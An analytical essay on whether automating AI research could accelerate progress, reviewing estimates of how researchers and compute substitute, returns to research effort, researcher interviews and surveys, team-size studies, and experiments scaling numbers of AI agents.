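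Better algorithms don't increase the number of useful trials a company can run if it also uses them to train a stronger frontier model. Suppose a company has 300 units of compute for its frontier run and 100 for research, and a useful trial takes 1% of the frontier run, or 3 units. It can run 33 trials. If its algorithms become twice as efficient, the same 300 units train a model that would have taken 600 before. The research compute also does twice as much, but so must each trial to stay relevant to the stronger model. In the formula, efficiency multiplies both research compute and training compute, so it cancels out, and the company can still run 33 trials.

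If the company instead kept performance at the old level, its frontier run would take 150 units and each trial 1.5, so the same 100 units would be enough for 66 trials. AI companies have mostly used efficiency gains to train stronger models, so the cancellation is a fairly good description of the past. But a company that wanted to speed up research without adding chips could hold performance constant, at least for a while.

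Using experiments as the input also changes the relevant price. Chips got cheaper, but training runs grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still devoted a growing share of their research budgets to compute and a shrinking share to pay. If researchers could easily replace experiments, companies would have shifted spending toward pay instead.

The estimated elasticity is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 when data errors are taken into account. The formula doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that each researcher needs a fixed number of near-frontier experiments, so hiring more researchers without running more experiments would achieve nothing. With the larger standard error, the estimate is consistent with values up to about 0.7, the manufacturing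 figure, so even at face value it doesn't rule out some benefit from more researchers.

### Weaknesses in the data

The headcounts come from PitchBook, a business database, and include everyone from researchers to sales staff. This biases the estimate if researchers' share of employees changed over time. OpenAI was a research laboratory in 2016 and had a large consumer business by 2024, so its research staff probably grew more slowly than its total staff. If so, compute per researcher rose faster than the data show, and the raw-compute estimate is too low.

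The wage figures are partly guesswork. Company accounts cover only DeepMind from 2014 to 2023 and OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, so Whitfill and Wu used job advertisements, salary websites and news reports for the rest.

The estimates of research compute are the weakest numbers. Whitfill and Wu took Epoch AI's estimates of the compute used to train each company's models and assumed that research compute was always a third of that. The ratio comes from a report that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training compute in 2024. But Epoch AI also estimates that final runs took only 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute that year, so everything else took about nine times as much as the final runs. Both figures can be right only if most of what OpenAI called training compute went to runs other than the final ones. Applying the ratio to released models alone therefore understates OpenAI's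 research compute by a factor of about 28.

An error of this kind would be harmless if it were constant, because it would change only the constant in the equation. But the true ratio probably changed. For the Allen Institute's Olmo models, the ratio of development to final-run GPU-hours rose from 0.7 to 4.6 in a single generation. If the ratio rose similarly at the AI companies, the raw-compute analysis understates the increase in compute per employee.

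The near-frontier estimate suffers more. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong. The equation behind it is

ln(K ÷ H) = σ × ln(w ÷ r) + (1 − σ) × ln(training compute) + constant

K on the left side of the regression is training compute divided by three, and training compute is also a control on the right. Once the regression accounts for training compute, only the number of employees is left to explain. The −0.10 therefore shows that headcount hardly varied with relative prices among years with similar training compute, and it provides no independent information about how many experiments anyone ran.

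The same problem weakens an argument for preferring the near-frontier version. Whitfill and Wu argue that if raw compute were the right input, adding training compute as a control should not change the elasticity, but the estimate fell from 2.58 to −0.10. However, any error or sudden jump in training compute appears on both sides of the equation, so the control could change the estimate even if raw compute were the right input.

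They also repeated both analyses with different data and methods:

| Version | Observations | Elasticity with raw compute | Elasticity with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward | 16 | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 27 | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Correction using local wages | 27 | 2.77 | 0.13 |

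Whitfill and Wu call the results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of the dividing line at 1. The difference between 0.89 and 1 may not matter for a long time, because with equal weights on labor and compute, an elasticity of 0.89 puts the ceiling at more than 300 times the present speed. The estimate for 2020 onward has a standard error of 0.67, so it doesn't establish that the elasticity is above 1.

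The correction in the last row addresses a possible hidden cause. Better software tools, for example, could make AI researchers more valuable and let each use more compute. Pay and compute per employee would then rise together even if researchers and compute could not replace each other. To correct for this, Whitfill and Wu used only the part of the relative price that local wages for skilled workers predict, assuming that those wages affect AI research only through the cost of hiring.

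This doesn't solve the larger problem that chip prices, training runs and headcounts all followed steady trends. Companies bought more compute largely because bigger models worked better, but the raw-compute analysis attributes the whole increase to cheaper chips. Because the four companies followed similar paths, the 27 observations contain much less information than 27 independent ones would.

### Ten years of rising compute per researcher

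Research compute has grown 10-million-fold since 2012, as Greenblatt pointed out, while the number of researchers has grown far less. This gives a different reason to doubt that labor and raw compute are strong complements. Suppose compute grew 10,000 times as much as labor. If the two had mattered equally at the start and the elasticity were 0.7, doubling the chips would now speed up research by only about 1.5%, because researchers would be so scarce relative to chips. Companies would then have little reason to buy more chips for research, yet they spend heavily on them, and researchers keep asking for more.

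The argument works well against a low elasticity between researchers and raw compute, but less well if the input is near-frontier experiments. If research compute and the compute used in a frontier run both grow a millionfold, a company can run the same number of near-frontier experiments as before. It has to keep buying compute to maintain that number, which would also explain the rising spending. The same history is therefore compatible with a low elasticity between researchers and experiments.

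Forethought's counterargument, that such experiments became scarcer worldwide without slowing progress, applies to the industry as a whole. A single company that raised its research budget in step with its largest run would not have faced that scarcity. I find another of Forethought's arguments stronger. Companies can improve AI in several ways, such as extrapolating from small trials, designing better experiments, building software around finished models or using models to generate data. If labor became abundant, they would favor the methods that need the least compute. An elasticity calculated from past spending reflects the methods they chose when skilled researchers were scarce.

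### Returns to research effort

Other studies leave substitution aside and ask how much improvement a given increase in research effort has brought. They use the formula for duplicated work, in which λ measures the immediate benefit of more researchers and β how quickly improvements get harder to find. The return to research is r = λ ÷ β. When effort and efficiency both grow at steady rates,

r = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

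With a return of 0.5, research effort has to double twice for efficiency to double once.

A return of 1 is an important threshold if AI systems take over the research. Doubling their efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many of them, so research effort grows along with efficiency. Each doubling then takes less time than the one before if the return is above 1, and more time if it is below 1.

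The best-known estimates are for the wider economy. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reanalyzed data from a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on whether ideas are getting harder to find. Between 1948 and 2014, US research effort grew by 5.15% a year, or about 28-fold in total, while productivity grew by 1.41% a year, or 2.5-fold. Dividing annual productivity growth by annual growth in research effort gives a return of 0.27. Bloom and colleagues estimated 0.32 using a slightly different method.

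These figures assume that research drove the growth in productivity, but the data offer little support for this. The two series rise together so closely, with a correlation of 0.974, that 67 years of data contain about as much information for separating λ from β as three independent observations would. Erdil and colleagues estimated λ at 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82, so they couldn't rule out that it was zero and that extra researchers made no difference. They conclude only that anyone who believes research raised productivity must have reasons beyond these two series.

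Estimates for AI are higher. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill calculated returns of 1.2 to 1.9 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The 90% intervals are wide, at 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, and only the last lies entirely above 1. If the returns stayed at the central values and nothing else slowed research, fully automated research would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

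That timing depends on λ and β separately, not only on their ratio. The calculation uses averages of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies research output by 2.6, as if they never duplicated work or waited for one another. This is implausible, probably because the two numbers are difficult to estimate separately. If both were half as large, the return would be the same, but a tenfold speedup would take about 32 months instead of 17.

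The measure of effort is also crude. Ho and Whitfill counted the authors who published in each field, which misses ideas from other fields. Language models, for example, use residual connections, which came from computer vision. The error could go in either direction, depending on whether neighboring fields grew faster or slower than the field being measured.

Leaving out compute, which grew alongside the number of authors, is a more serious problem. Whitfill and Wu worked out what the return has to be for automated research to accelerate on fixed compute, and the answer depends on the elasticity of substitution:

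- If the elasticity is above 1, a return above 1 is enough.
- If the elasticity is exactly 1, the return multiplied by labor's share of research effort must exceed 1.
- If the elasticity is below 1, more labor eventually stops helping, and research accelerates indefinitely only if ideas get easier to find as efficiency improves.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If that is labor's share, an elasticity of 1 reduces the returns from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6, well below what acceleration requires. The same historical record is therefore consistent with either an explosion or a slowdown, depending on the elasticity that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure.

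### How much research each AI improvement has to add

Cunningham and colleagues used more recent data to ask whether AI is already improving itself fast enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. Their condition is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on AI capability > 1

They use 1 for the return to research because algorithmic efficiency, the number of researchers and experimental compute have each roughly tripled every year. They measure research effort as an average of all inputs, weighted by spending, so it includes compute, unlike Ho and Whitfill's count of authors.

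The other two numbers depend on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. When training compute doubles, the score rises by about 4.5 points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling efficiency has the same effect. In their units this gives 6.5 for the effect of efficiency on capability, so the effect of capability on research effort has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. This means each additional point on the index would have to increase research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

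The actual productivity gain seems to have been smaller than 15% per point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI for engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Engineers at Anthropic later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9% per point, compounded. At 15% per point, they would have been more than nine times as productive.

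Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high. It also covers only labor, not research as a whole. If labor accounts for a third of research effort, a fourfold increase in labor multiplies total research effort by only 1.6, or about 3% per point.

But 9% is an average, and the effect has probably been growing. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last 8 of the 16 points, it would have been about 19% a point, which is above the threshold. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* says that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. It reports that the share of Anthropic's R&D work done by AI with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

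The threshold is no more certain than the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, for which published estimates range from 1.6× to 60×. The table shows how the threshold changes with this gain if research effort still triples every year.

| Efficiency gain per year | Return to research | Increase in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 0.4 | 36% |
| 3× | 1.0 | 15% |
| 4× | 1.3 | 12% |
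| 10× | 2.1 | 7% |

At 10× a year, Epoch AI's best guess for all training, the required increase is 7%, so the 9% estimate would already be enough. The calibration is weak evidence that AI progress has not yet become self-sustaining, and it is most useful for showing which quantities to measure.

### Tests that could replace the estimates

Companies could supply some of the missing data from their own accounts. Cunningham and colleagues ask for headcounts that separate researchers from engineers, and for research spending divided among people, experiments and AI systems that do research. These figures would replace the assumption that research takes a third as much compute as training, but they wouldn't remove the common trends. Removing those would require an experiment that randomly assigns labor and compute. Whitfill and Wu plan randomized trials to measure the elasticity.

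The proposed survey, which would ask research managers about doubling researchers, compute or both, could also help measure the elasticity. Labor and compute are complements if the product of the gains from doubling each alone is smaller than the gain from doubling both, and substitutes if it is larger. The table shows the gains calculated with the constant-elasticity formula with equal weights, where doubling both inputs doubles progress and multiplying both by ten multiplies progress by ten.

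| Elasticity | Twice one input | Product of the two gains | Ten times one input | Product of the two gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00× | 1.00× | 1.0× | 1× |
| 0.5 | 1.33× | 1.78× | 1.8× | 3.3× |
| 1 | 1.41× | 2.00× | 3.2× | 10× |
| 2.58 | 1.47× | 2.15× | 4.6× | 21× |

No manager can guess accurately enough to distinguish 1.78 from 2.15, so asking about a doubling would identify the elasticity only if it were close to zero. Asking about a tenfold increase would separate the cases much better, but few managers have seen one. They may find it easier to say what they would lose if they had only a tenth of their staff or chips.

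A company could test the effect of a compute cut directly by giving randomly chosen teams a tenth of their usual amount for a few months. Teams would have to not share results during the trial, or those with less compute would benefit from experiments run by the others. The company would also have to check the winning ideas in a run close to full size, because a team with little compute might otherwise appear to do well by finding improvements that work only in small models.

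## Interviews, surveys and the record of research teams

Until a company runs such a trial, outsiders must rely on what researchers expect and on what happened to teams of different sizes. Researchers know what holds up their projects, but few have worked with many more colleagues on the same number of chips, so their estimates are partly guesses.

### What researchers expect from 900 times the labor

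Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine a company replacing each employee with 30 digital copies that had the same skills but thought 30 times as fast, which would multiply its research labor by 900. The copies had their own chips to run on, and the company's compute for training and experiments kept growing at the rate it would have without them.

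Most of the five thought the time needed to run experiments would be the main constraint. One said experiments were already waiting for chips. The table shows the overall speedup in AI progress each researcher expected, and the speedup they expected from four specific improvements. The first three apply to the experimental part of a project and the last to the whole project.

| Researcher | Overall progress | No bugs | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments where possible | Better allocation of people and chips |
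|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5–3× | 1.3× | 1.15× | 1.05× | 1.2× |
| 2 | 3.3× | 1.5–2× | Less than fixing bugs | More than fixing bugs | Similar to fixing bugs |
| 3 | 20× | 2–5× | 2–4× | 10× | 10–100× |
| 4 | 2.5–10× | 2–5× | 2–5× | Very large | Very little |
| 5 | 3–10× | 1.05× | 1.1–1.15× | 1.15–1.2× | 1.05× |

Forethought summarizes the overall estimates as ranging from 2 to 20 times. In the constant-elasticity formula with equal weights, 900 times the labor gives 2 times the output at an elasticity of 0.5, 10 times at 0.83 and 17 times at 0.91. The interviews are therefore consistent with most of the range in which labor and compute are complements.

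The specific estimates don't match the overall ones either. Researcher 5's four gains multiply to at most about 1.5×, so most of the expected speedup would have to come from something else, such as faster coding. Researcher 3's gains multiply to at least 400×, far more than the overall estimate of 20×. The gains may overlap, but it seems unlikely that any of the researchers calculated their overall estimate from the specific ones.

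The scenario also makes the overall estimates hard to interpret. Ten years of normal progress includes ten years of growth in compute, but Researcher 1 expected the same progress in four or five years, with only that many years of growth. If compute grows fourfold a year, even this cautious estimate, taken literally, implies that gains in algorithmic efficiency would make up for having 1,000 to 4,000 times less compute. The interviewees may not have adjusted for this.

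The interviewees' reasons are more useful than their numbers. They said that small experiments take more time to code than to run, so faster coding would allow many more of them. Large experiments would benefit less, because researchers usually find bugs at small scale first and already plan chip use carefully. Small experiments also can't replace all large ones. One interviewee suggested that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, may not improve GPT-2 even though it works on GPT-3, so someone who had tested it only on GPT-2 might have dropped it.

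Another interviewee thought fine-tuning was limited more by talent than by compute, so additional researchers could produce many more specialized models. Several expected better choices of experiments, though one doubted that even near-perfect choices would be much better than those competent researchers already make.

Forethought found the interviewees through its authors' professional networks and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fast progress. The interviewers also read out a list of possible efficiency gains, which may have led them to think of more ways around the compute shortage than the interviewees would have on their own.

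### Time spent on engineering

Epoch AI's earlier interviews suggest a larger role for labor. Owen (2024) spoke to eight researchers in companies, universities and nonprofits for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. They described planning and forming hypotheses as essential but fairly quick, while coding and debugging took much longer, even for senior people. Six thought that an AI system that could implement well-defined experiments and fix difficult bugs would automate a substantial part of their working hours.

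This doesn't contradict Forethought's interviews, because hours of work are different from waiting time. Researchers who coded faster would still have to wait for training runs, and if the chips were already busy with other people's runs, the company might not complete more experiments overall. Owen's interviewees also said that AI agents might need a lot of compute themselves, especially if they ran their own experiments.

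Six of the eight doubted that AI would soon be able to do this engineering work. Two years later, by Anthropic's estimate, AI was doing about a quarter of the company's R&D with only high-level supervision. Researchers can evidently describe their current work well and still misjudge how soon it will change.

A larger set of interviews provides limited evidence about experiments. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. In 10 interviews, limited compute came up as a reason for companies to keep their best models to themselves, since chips that serve customers can't be used for research. One participant guessed that $100,000 of compute might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries. This is an estimate of what AI labor could cost,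 not of how much the extra labor would achieve.

Academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than employees of frontier companies. The employees know more about how those companies work, but people who expect fast progress may also be more likely to join them.

### Accounts from people who train models

Sholto Douglas, who then worked on Google's Gemini models, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2024 that a surprising amount of the work goes into understanding why an idea failed. He said many researchers have long lists of ideas but find it difficult to choose among them, because a change that helps small models can hurt large ones. He added that published scaling curves look smooth partly because companies leave out the ideas whose curves flattened or turned the wrong way.

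Every pretraining team has to divide its compute between research and scaling up its best recipe. A team that spent too long improving small models could end up with methods that don't work at scale. Large runs also reveal problems that researchers can try to fix in the next generation. Final training runs are therefore partly experiments, although their compute is all counted as final training.

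Douglas guessed that ten times the compute might make Gemini's research go five times as fast. That implies an elasticity of about 0.7, because 10 to the power of 0.7 is about 5, though the host put it at 0.5. If ten times the researchers and ten times the chips together would bring ten times the progress, the elasticity for researchers is 0.3, and doubling them alone would multiply progress by 1.23. The estimate that labor makes up a third of research costs implies a similar gain. But Douglas was answering on the spot, and an organization with ten times the researchers and chips might well make less than ten times the progress.

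Douglas also asked why AI companies couldn't already use hundreds or thousands more people if additional labor is so valuable. Google had around 180,000 employees, including many excellent engineers. He thought compute and "taste", meaning judgment about which ideas are worth pursuing, were scarcer than engineering. Large teams also need a codebase that many people can use at once. This makes the codebase more complicated and slows each person down, in line with Brooks's law.

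Trenton Bricken, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, immediately objected that his own team did need more engineers. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, often one that someone else has already trained, so they presumably depend less on large training runs. When the two returned to the Dwarkesh Podcast in May 2025, Bricken's team had grown sixfold since he joined but still couldn't cover all the obvious projects. He was mentoring one project in a fellowship program but had wanted people for five.

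Douglas, too, now emphasized a shortage of people. He said AI companies were far from perfectly run, with staff under great time pressure and many parts of the work neglected. He thought AI was worse at using ordinary computer programs than at coding partly because companies had assigned more people to coding. This doesn't necessarily contradict his earlier account, because that was mostly about pretraining. Extra staff help more with building training tasks or tools than with testing an architecture at scale.

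Douglas also said that Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, reports that only about 5% of his ideas work. At that rate, finding one improvement takes 20 trials on average. Douglas thought that speeding up someone like Shazeer a hundredfold would still have dramatic effects, but the host pointed out that Shazeer already lacks the compute to try all his ideas. The benefit would depend on whether the extra thinking time raised his success rate.

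### Why people misjudge their own productivity

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about how AI tools affected their work. Academics and PhD students made up 37% of the sample, and most of the others were software engineers, researchers outside universities, founders or managers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question.

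The value of researchers' work can rise less than their speed because they change which tasks they do. For example, a researcher may use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the project may not need a dashboard. A company that counted such tasks would overstate its progress toward a better model.

The answers also depend on how people imagine working without AI. METR asked respondents how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI, and how much of the value they would still have produced. Someone who would have needed two months instead of one should have produced half the value, so the two answers should have been roughly reciprocal, but they differed noticeably from that pattern.

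METR had found much larger errors in an earlier experiment with 16 developers, who overestimated AI's effect on their working time by about 40 percentage points, enough to make a 20% slowdown feel like a 20% speedup. In the 2026 survey, METR's own employees reported smaller gains than any other group. They may have known about the earlier result and corrected for it, they may have overcorrected, or they may do different work. METR leans slightly toward the first explanation.

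METR also looked closely at seven people who had given at least two estimates of 10× or more. Only two had public work that METR could check, and it concluded that both had overstated their gains. The sample also has problems, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, its staff and their contacts responded far more often, and heavy users of AI tools reported larger gains.

Controlled trials don't rely on what people remember or imagine, but they need participants who are willing to work without AI when told to. In an update on its developer trials, METR (2026) proposed shorter, more intensive experiments and possibly higher pay to improve compliance and reduce selection problems. For surveys, it recommended asking managers or productivity researchers about their companies' employees, since they may judge more accurately than the employees do.

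Even accurate answers would measure a worker's output rather than the pace of research, which also depends on compute. The medians of 1.3× for 2025 and 2× for 2026 come from the same survey, so the apparent increase relies partly on people's memory of the year before.

### Small teams and disruptive papers

Records of published work don't depend on anyone's memory. The best-known study of team size is *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017), published in *Nature* in 2019. The published version covers 44 million articles, 5 million patents and 16 million software projects, according to UChicago News' *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech*. The study found that small teams were more likely to open new directions and large teams to develop existing ones.

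The study measured this with the disruption index:

disruption = (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite a paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite only the references. A score of 1 means that all these later papers cite the paper without its references, and −1 means that they all cite them together.

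In the 2017 version, solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5% for citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% for disruption. Some of the difference arises because different people and topics suit different team sizes, but nearly two-thirds of the effect remained when Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same author and controlled for topic. Computer science and engineering were exceptions. The data contained only journal articles, but these fields publish much of their work at conferences, so the result is an especially weak guide to AI research.

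Critics argue that the index itself favors small teams. Large teams tend to list more references, and a longer list can lower a paper's score even when the research is the same. Suppose 60 later papers cite only the paper being scored, 20 cite it with its references, and 120 cite only the references. Its score is (60 − 20) ÷ 200, or 0.2. Now suppose the paper had listed one additional reference, cited by 20 of the first 60 papers and by 200 papers not yet counted. The counts become 40, 40 and 320, and the score falls to zero.

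Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, controlled for this and for the growth in citations over time. Disruption then rose with team size, but by only 0.09 standard deviations between teams of 2 and 25. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, replied that Petersen and colleagues had counted only five years of citations. Work by small teams often takes longer to gain recognition, and the advantage of small teams returned when citations were counted over ten years or more.

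In *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, Leibel and Bornmann (2025) tried to settle the dispute by running 60 statistical models they considered equally plausible. In 58 of them, larger teams were significantly less disruptive. But on average, teams of two and seven differed by only about 5% of a standard deviation, compared with 30% between a typical author and one in the top tenth.

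The latest study, *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026), reverses the finding. Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until their reference lists were as short as those of solo authors. Disruption then increased with team size, even when measured over 30 years of citations, so a short citation window can't explain the result. They also calculated disruption relative to one reference at a time and averaged the scores. On this measure, the mean rose from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The measure also distinguished prize-winning and other celebrated papers from ordinary ones much better than the original index.

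The new measure may be biased in the other direction, toward large teams, because it favors frequently cited papers and large teams receive more citations. If a paper has 1,000 citations, 100 of them shared with a reference that 500 other papers cite, its score relative to that reference is 800 ÷ 1,500, or 0.53. A paper with 10 citations, 1 of them shared with the same reference, scores only 8 ÷ 510, or 0.02. Huang and Xie don't claim that adding authors causes disruption.

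The effect of team size on disruption is probably small, and its direction remains uncertain. None of these studies measured compute, and the number of authors on a paper differs from the number of researchers in a company, since a large company can divide its staff into many small teams. James Evans, who co-wrote the 2019 study, similarly recommends funding many small, largely separate scientific projects, though he and his colleagues accept that some experiments, such as the Large Hadron Collider, need a single large collaboration.

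### DeepSeek and Meta

DeepSeek is a popular example of good researchers making up for a shortage of chips. It came close to OpenAI's o1 on some benchmarks with an estimated tenth of the training compute, and it doesn't seem to have done this by outbidding its rivals for staff. According to Epoch AI, junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, a ratio of about two to one even after allowing for China's lower cost of living.

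Bricken and Douglas admire DeepSeek's researchers but think timing explains much of the low cost of its model. Bricken says the model that drew so much attention came out nine months after Claude 3 Sonnet, and that Anthropic could by then have retrained its own model at a similar cost. If efficiency improves 3× a year, the compute needed for a given performance falls by a factor of 2.3 in nine months. If it improves 10× a year, the factor is 5.6. Douglas adds that DeepSeek could catch up with o1 quickly because companies were still using little compute for reinforcement learning, so DeepSeek had enough to match OpenAI. He expected the gap in compute to matter more as those runs grew.

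The chip shortage did influence what DeepSeek worked on. Douglas points to a series of designs that saved the resource its chips had least of, first by doing more arithmetic to reduce memory traffic, then by reading less from memory. DeepSeek also adopted a method from Meta for predicting several tokens at once, which Meta hadn't used in its own Llama models. Douglas didn't know whether DeepSeek had tested the method sooner or Meta had found that it didn't help at scale. Outsiders can't tell whether the smaller company made better use of the idea without seeing the results of Meta's experiments.

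Epoch AI doubts that talent can make up for a tenfold difference in compute. Google and OpenAI, which have plenty of chips, developed transformers, scaling laws and reasoning models. But they also attract many of the best researchers, partly because they can pay more and offer more compute. Their record therefore can't be used to separate the effect of chips from that of people. The same problem affects the regressions by Whitfill and Wu, which include DeepSeek.

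Meta, by contrast, went on a hiring spree in 2025 for its new superintelligence lab. It had already trained a disappointing model, Behemoth, despite having plenty of chips, which shows that compute does not guarantee progress. Adding skilled people can help, as it did at ByteDance, where engineers sped up training runs. But Meta's case can't show how much the company would have gained from more researchers alone.

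The hiring isn't a clean test either, because comparing Meta's models before and after it would combine the effects of new staff, a new organization, a different strategy and any change in compute. Meta brought in new people after its existing approach had run into trouble, and considered replacing Behemoth with a model whose weights it would not publish. In April 2026, Epoch AI still regarded the results of the hiring as an open question.

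## Experiments that add AI researchers

AI agents allow a cleaner test of adding researchers than Meta's hiring spree. An agent is a language model that repeatedly writes code, runs it and uses the result to decide what to try next. Unlike a company hiring people, a developer can run one copy or a hundred copies of the same model with the same instructions, and can repeat the trial to see how much the result depends on luck.

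The outcome of a trial that adds agents depends on what the developer holds fixed. If four agents share one agent's budget, the trial shows whether dividing the work is better than letting one agent continue. If each agent gets the same number of hours, four agents use about four times as many tokens, so the trial shows how much extra spending can speed up the work. If each agent also gets its own chip, the trial adds compute as well as labor.

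### One budget, several agents

*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared three setups, each with the same token budget: one agent, four agents working separately, and a team of four. The team members could read one another's solutions, and three times during the run they discarded everything except the best solution so far and started again from there. All the agents used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The table shows averages over three runs.

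| Task | One agent | Four separate agents | Team that shares and restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contest problem (score in thousands, higher is better) | 795 | 964 | 1,103 |
| Algorithm design problem (score, higher is better) | 64.0 | 70.2 | 80.8 |
| Program for a simulated chip (cycles, lower is better) | 1,426 | 1,220 | 1,097 |
| Training a small language model (error, lower is better) | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.961 |

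Four separate agents scored 21% higher on average than one on the contest problem, but much of this gain came from avoiding bad runs. The single agent's best run scored 961, almost exactly the average for four agents. The gain could also be due to chance, because the single agent's scores varied so much that the difference between the averages is only about 1.3 times its standard error.

The language model task, in which agents edited a script that trains a model for five minutes, is the closest of the four to AI research. Four agents that each had a quarter of the budget did as well as one agent with all of it, which suggests that the single agent had stopped making much progress well before its money ran out.

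Tan and colleagues found that agents become more cautious as their record of past attempts grows. On the contest problem, the team's typical edit shrank from about 150 lines to 30 before the first restart. On the chip program, 532 of the single agents' 763 completed turns produced no new solution, and these turns took two-thirds of the money. Clearing the record helped even without extra agents. From the same stalled state, a single agent improved by 1.6% over its next 30 attempts if it kept its history, and by 4.5% at about half the cost if it started afresh. The team improved by 1.4% with its history and 9.2% without it. Some of the team's advantage in the table therefore comes from restarting rather than from having more agents.

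### More agents in the same time

Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agensh*, fixed the time at six hours and let spending grow with the number of agents. The agents had to rebuild five large programs from scratch, without internet access, and automatic tests measured how much of each program worked. With no agent in charge, they chose their own tasks, sent messages when their work overlapped and merged their code into a shared repository.

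| Agents | Tests passed, average of five programs | Tests passed, pandoc |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3% | 33.9% |
| 8 | 20.7% | – |
| 32 | 26.5% | – |
| 128 | 28.8% | 50.9% |
| 1,024 | – | 55.1% |

On pandoc, a document converter, each doubling of the number of agents added an average of 2.4 percentage points up to 128 agents, and 1.4 points beyond that. Adding agents still helped, so they had apparently not reached the kind of ceiling on parallel work that Trammell describes. At the largest scale, some agents specialized in merging other agents' code.

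This is a favorable case for a large team because a document converter has many parts that different agents can write at the same time, and a test quickly shows whether a part works. The 1,024 agents working for six hours also presumably used several hundred times as many tokens as one agent would. Zhan and colleagues don't compare the team with a single agent given the same number of tokens and more time.

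Adding agents sped up progress less when each trial took place in the physical world. In *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), each agent had its own robot and tried to develop a program to control it reliably. With eight agents and eight robots instead of one of each, the time needed to master pushing a T-shaped block into place fell from about five hours to two. Eight times the labor and equipment thus made the work 2.5 times as fast, a speedup of about 1.36 times for each doubling. Total robot time rose from about 5 hours to 16.

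Every agent had a robot, so a shortage of robots can't explain this. Xiao and colleagues found that agents in larger teams spent more time reading about one another's work while their robots stood idle. Token use also grew faster than team size. A company that doubled both its researchers and its chips could lose some of the benefit in the same way.

### A formula for agents and time

Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, measured the effect of more agents on 30 machine learning competitions from the website Kaggle. Each agent had its own chip and could build on solutions that the others had found. The score is the percentage of human entries that the system would have beaten. For agents based on Gemini 3.0, the team fitted this formula:

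score = 100 × g ÷ (g + 1)

g = 0.973 × log(2.631 × t + 1) × log(4.854 × N + 1)

N is the number of agents, t is the time in hours, and the logarithms are to base 10. For one agent working for 24 hours, the two logarithms are 1.81 and 0.77, so g is 1.35 and the formula gives a score of 57, compared with a measured score of 56.8. The table gives the formula's results for other combinations of N and t.

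| Agents | Hours | GPU-hours | Predicted score | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24 | 57 | 56.8 |
| 2 | 12 | 24 | 60 | – |
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 61 | – |
| 8 | 3 | 24 | 60 | 59.9 |
| 4 | 24 | 96 | 70 | 71.2 |
| 8 | 24 | 192 | 74 | 71.8 |

With 24 GPU-hours in total, eight agents score only slightly better than one. They finish in an eighth of the time but need eight chips at once. Most of the improvement in the last two rows comes from the extra GPU-hours. By the formula, the best number of agents grows with the square root of the compute budget, so a company with four times the GPU-hours should use twice as many agents for twice as long.

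The formula probably overstates the benefit of large teams. It predicts a gain of 4 points from running eight agents instead of four for 24 hours, but the measured gain was 0.6, well within the margin of error. After 72 hours, four agents scored slightly higher than eight, at 76.5 against 76.0. The formula also assumes that the score approaches 100 as the number of agents grows, so it can't show whether scores level off below that.

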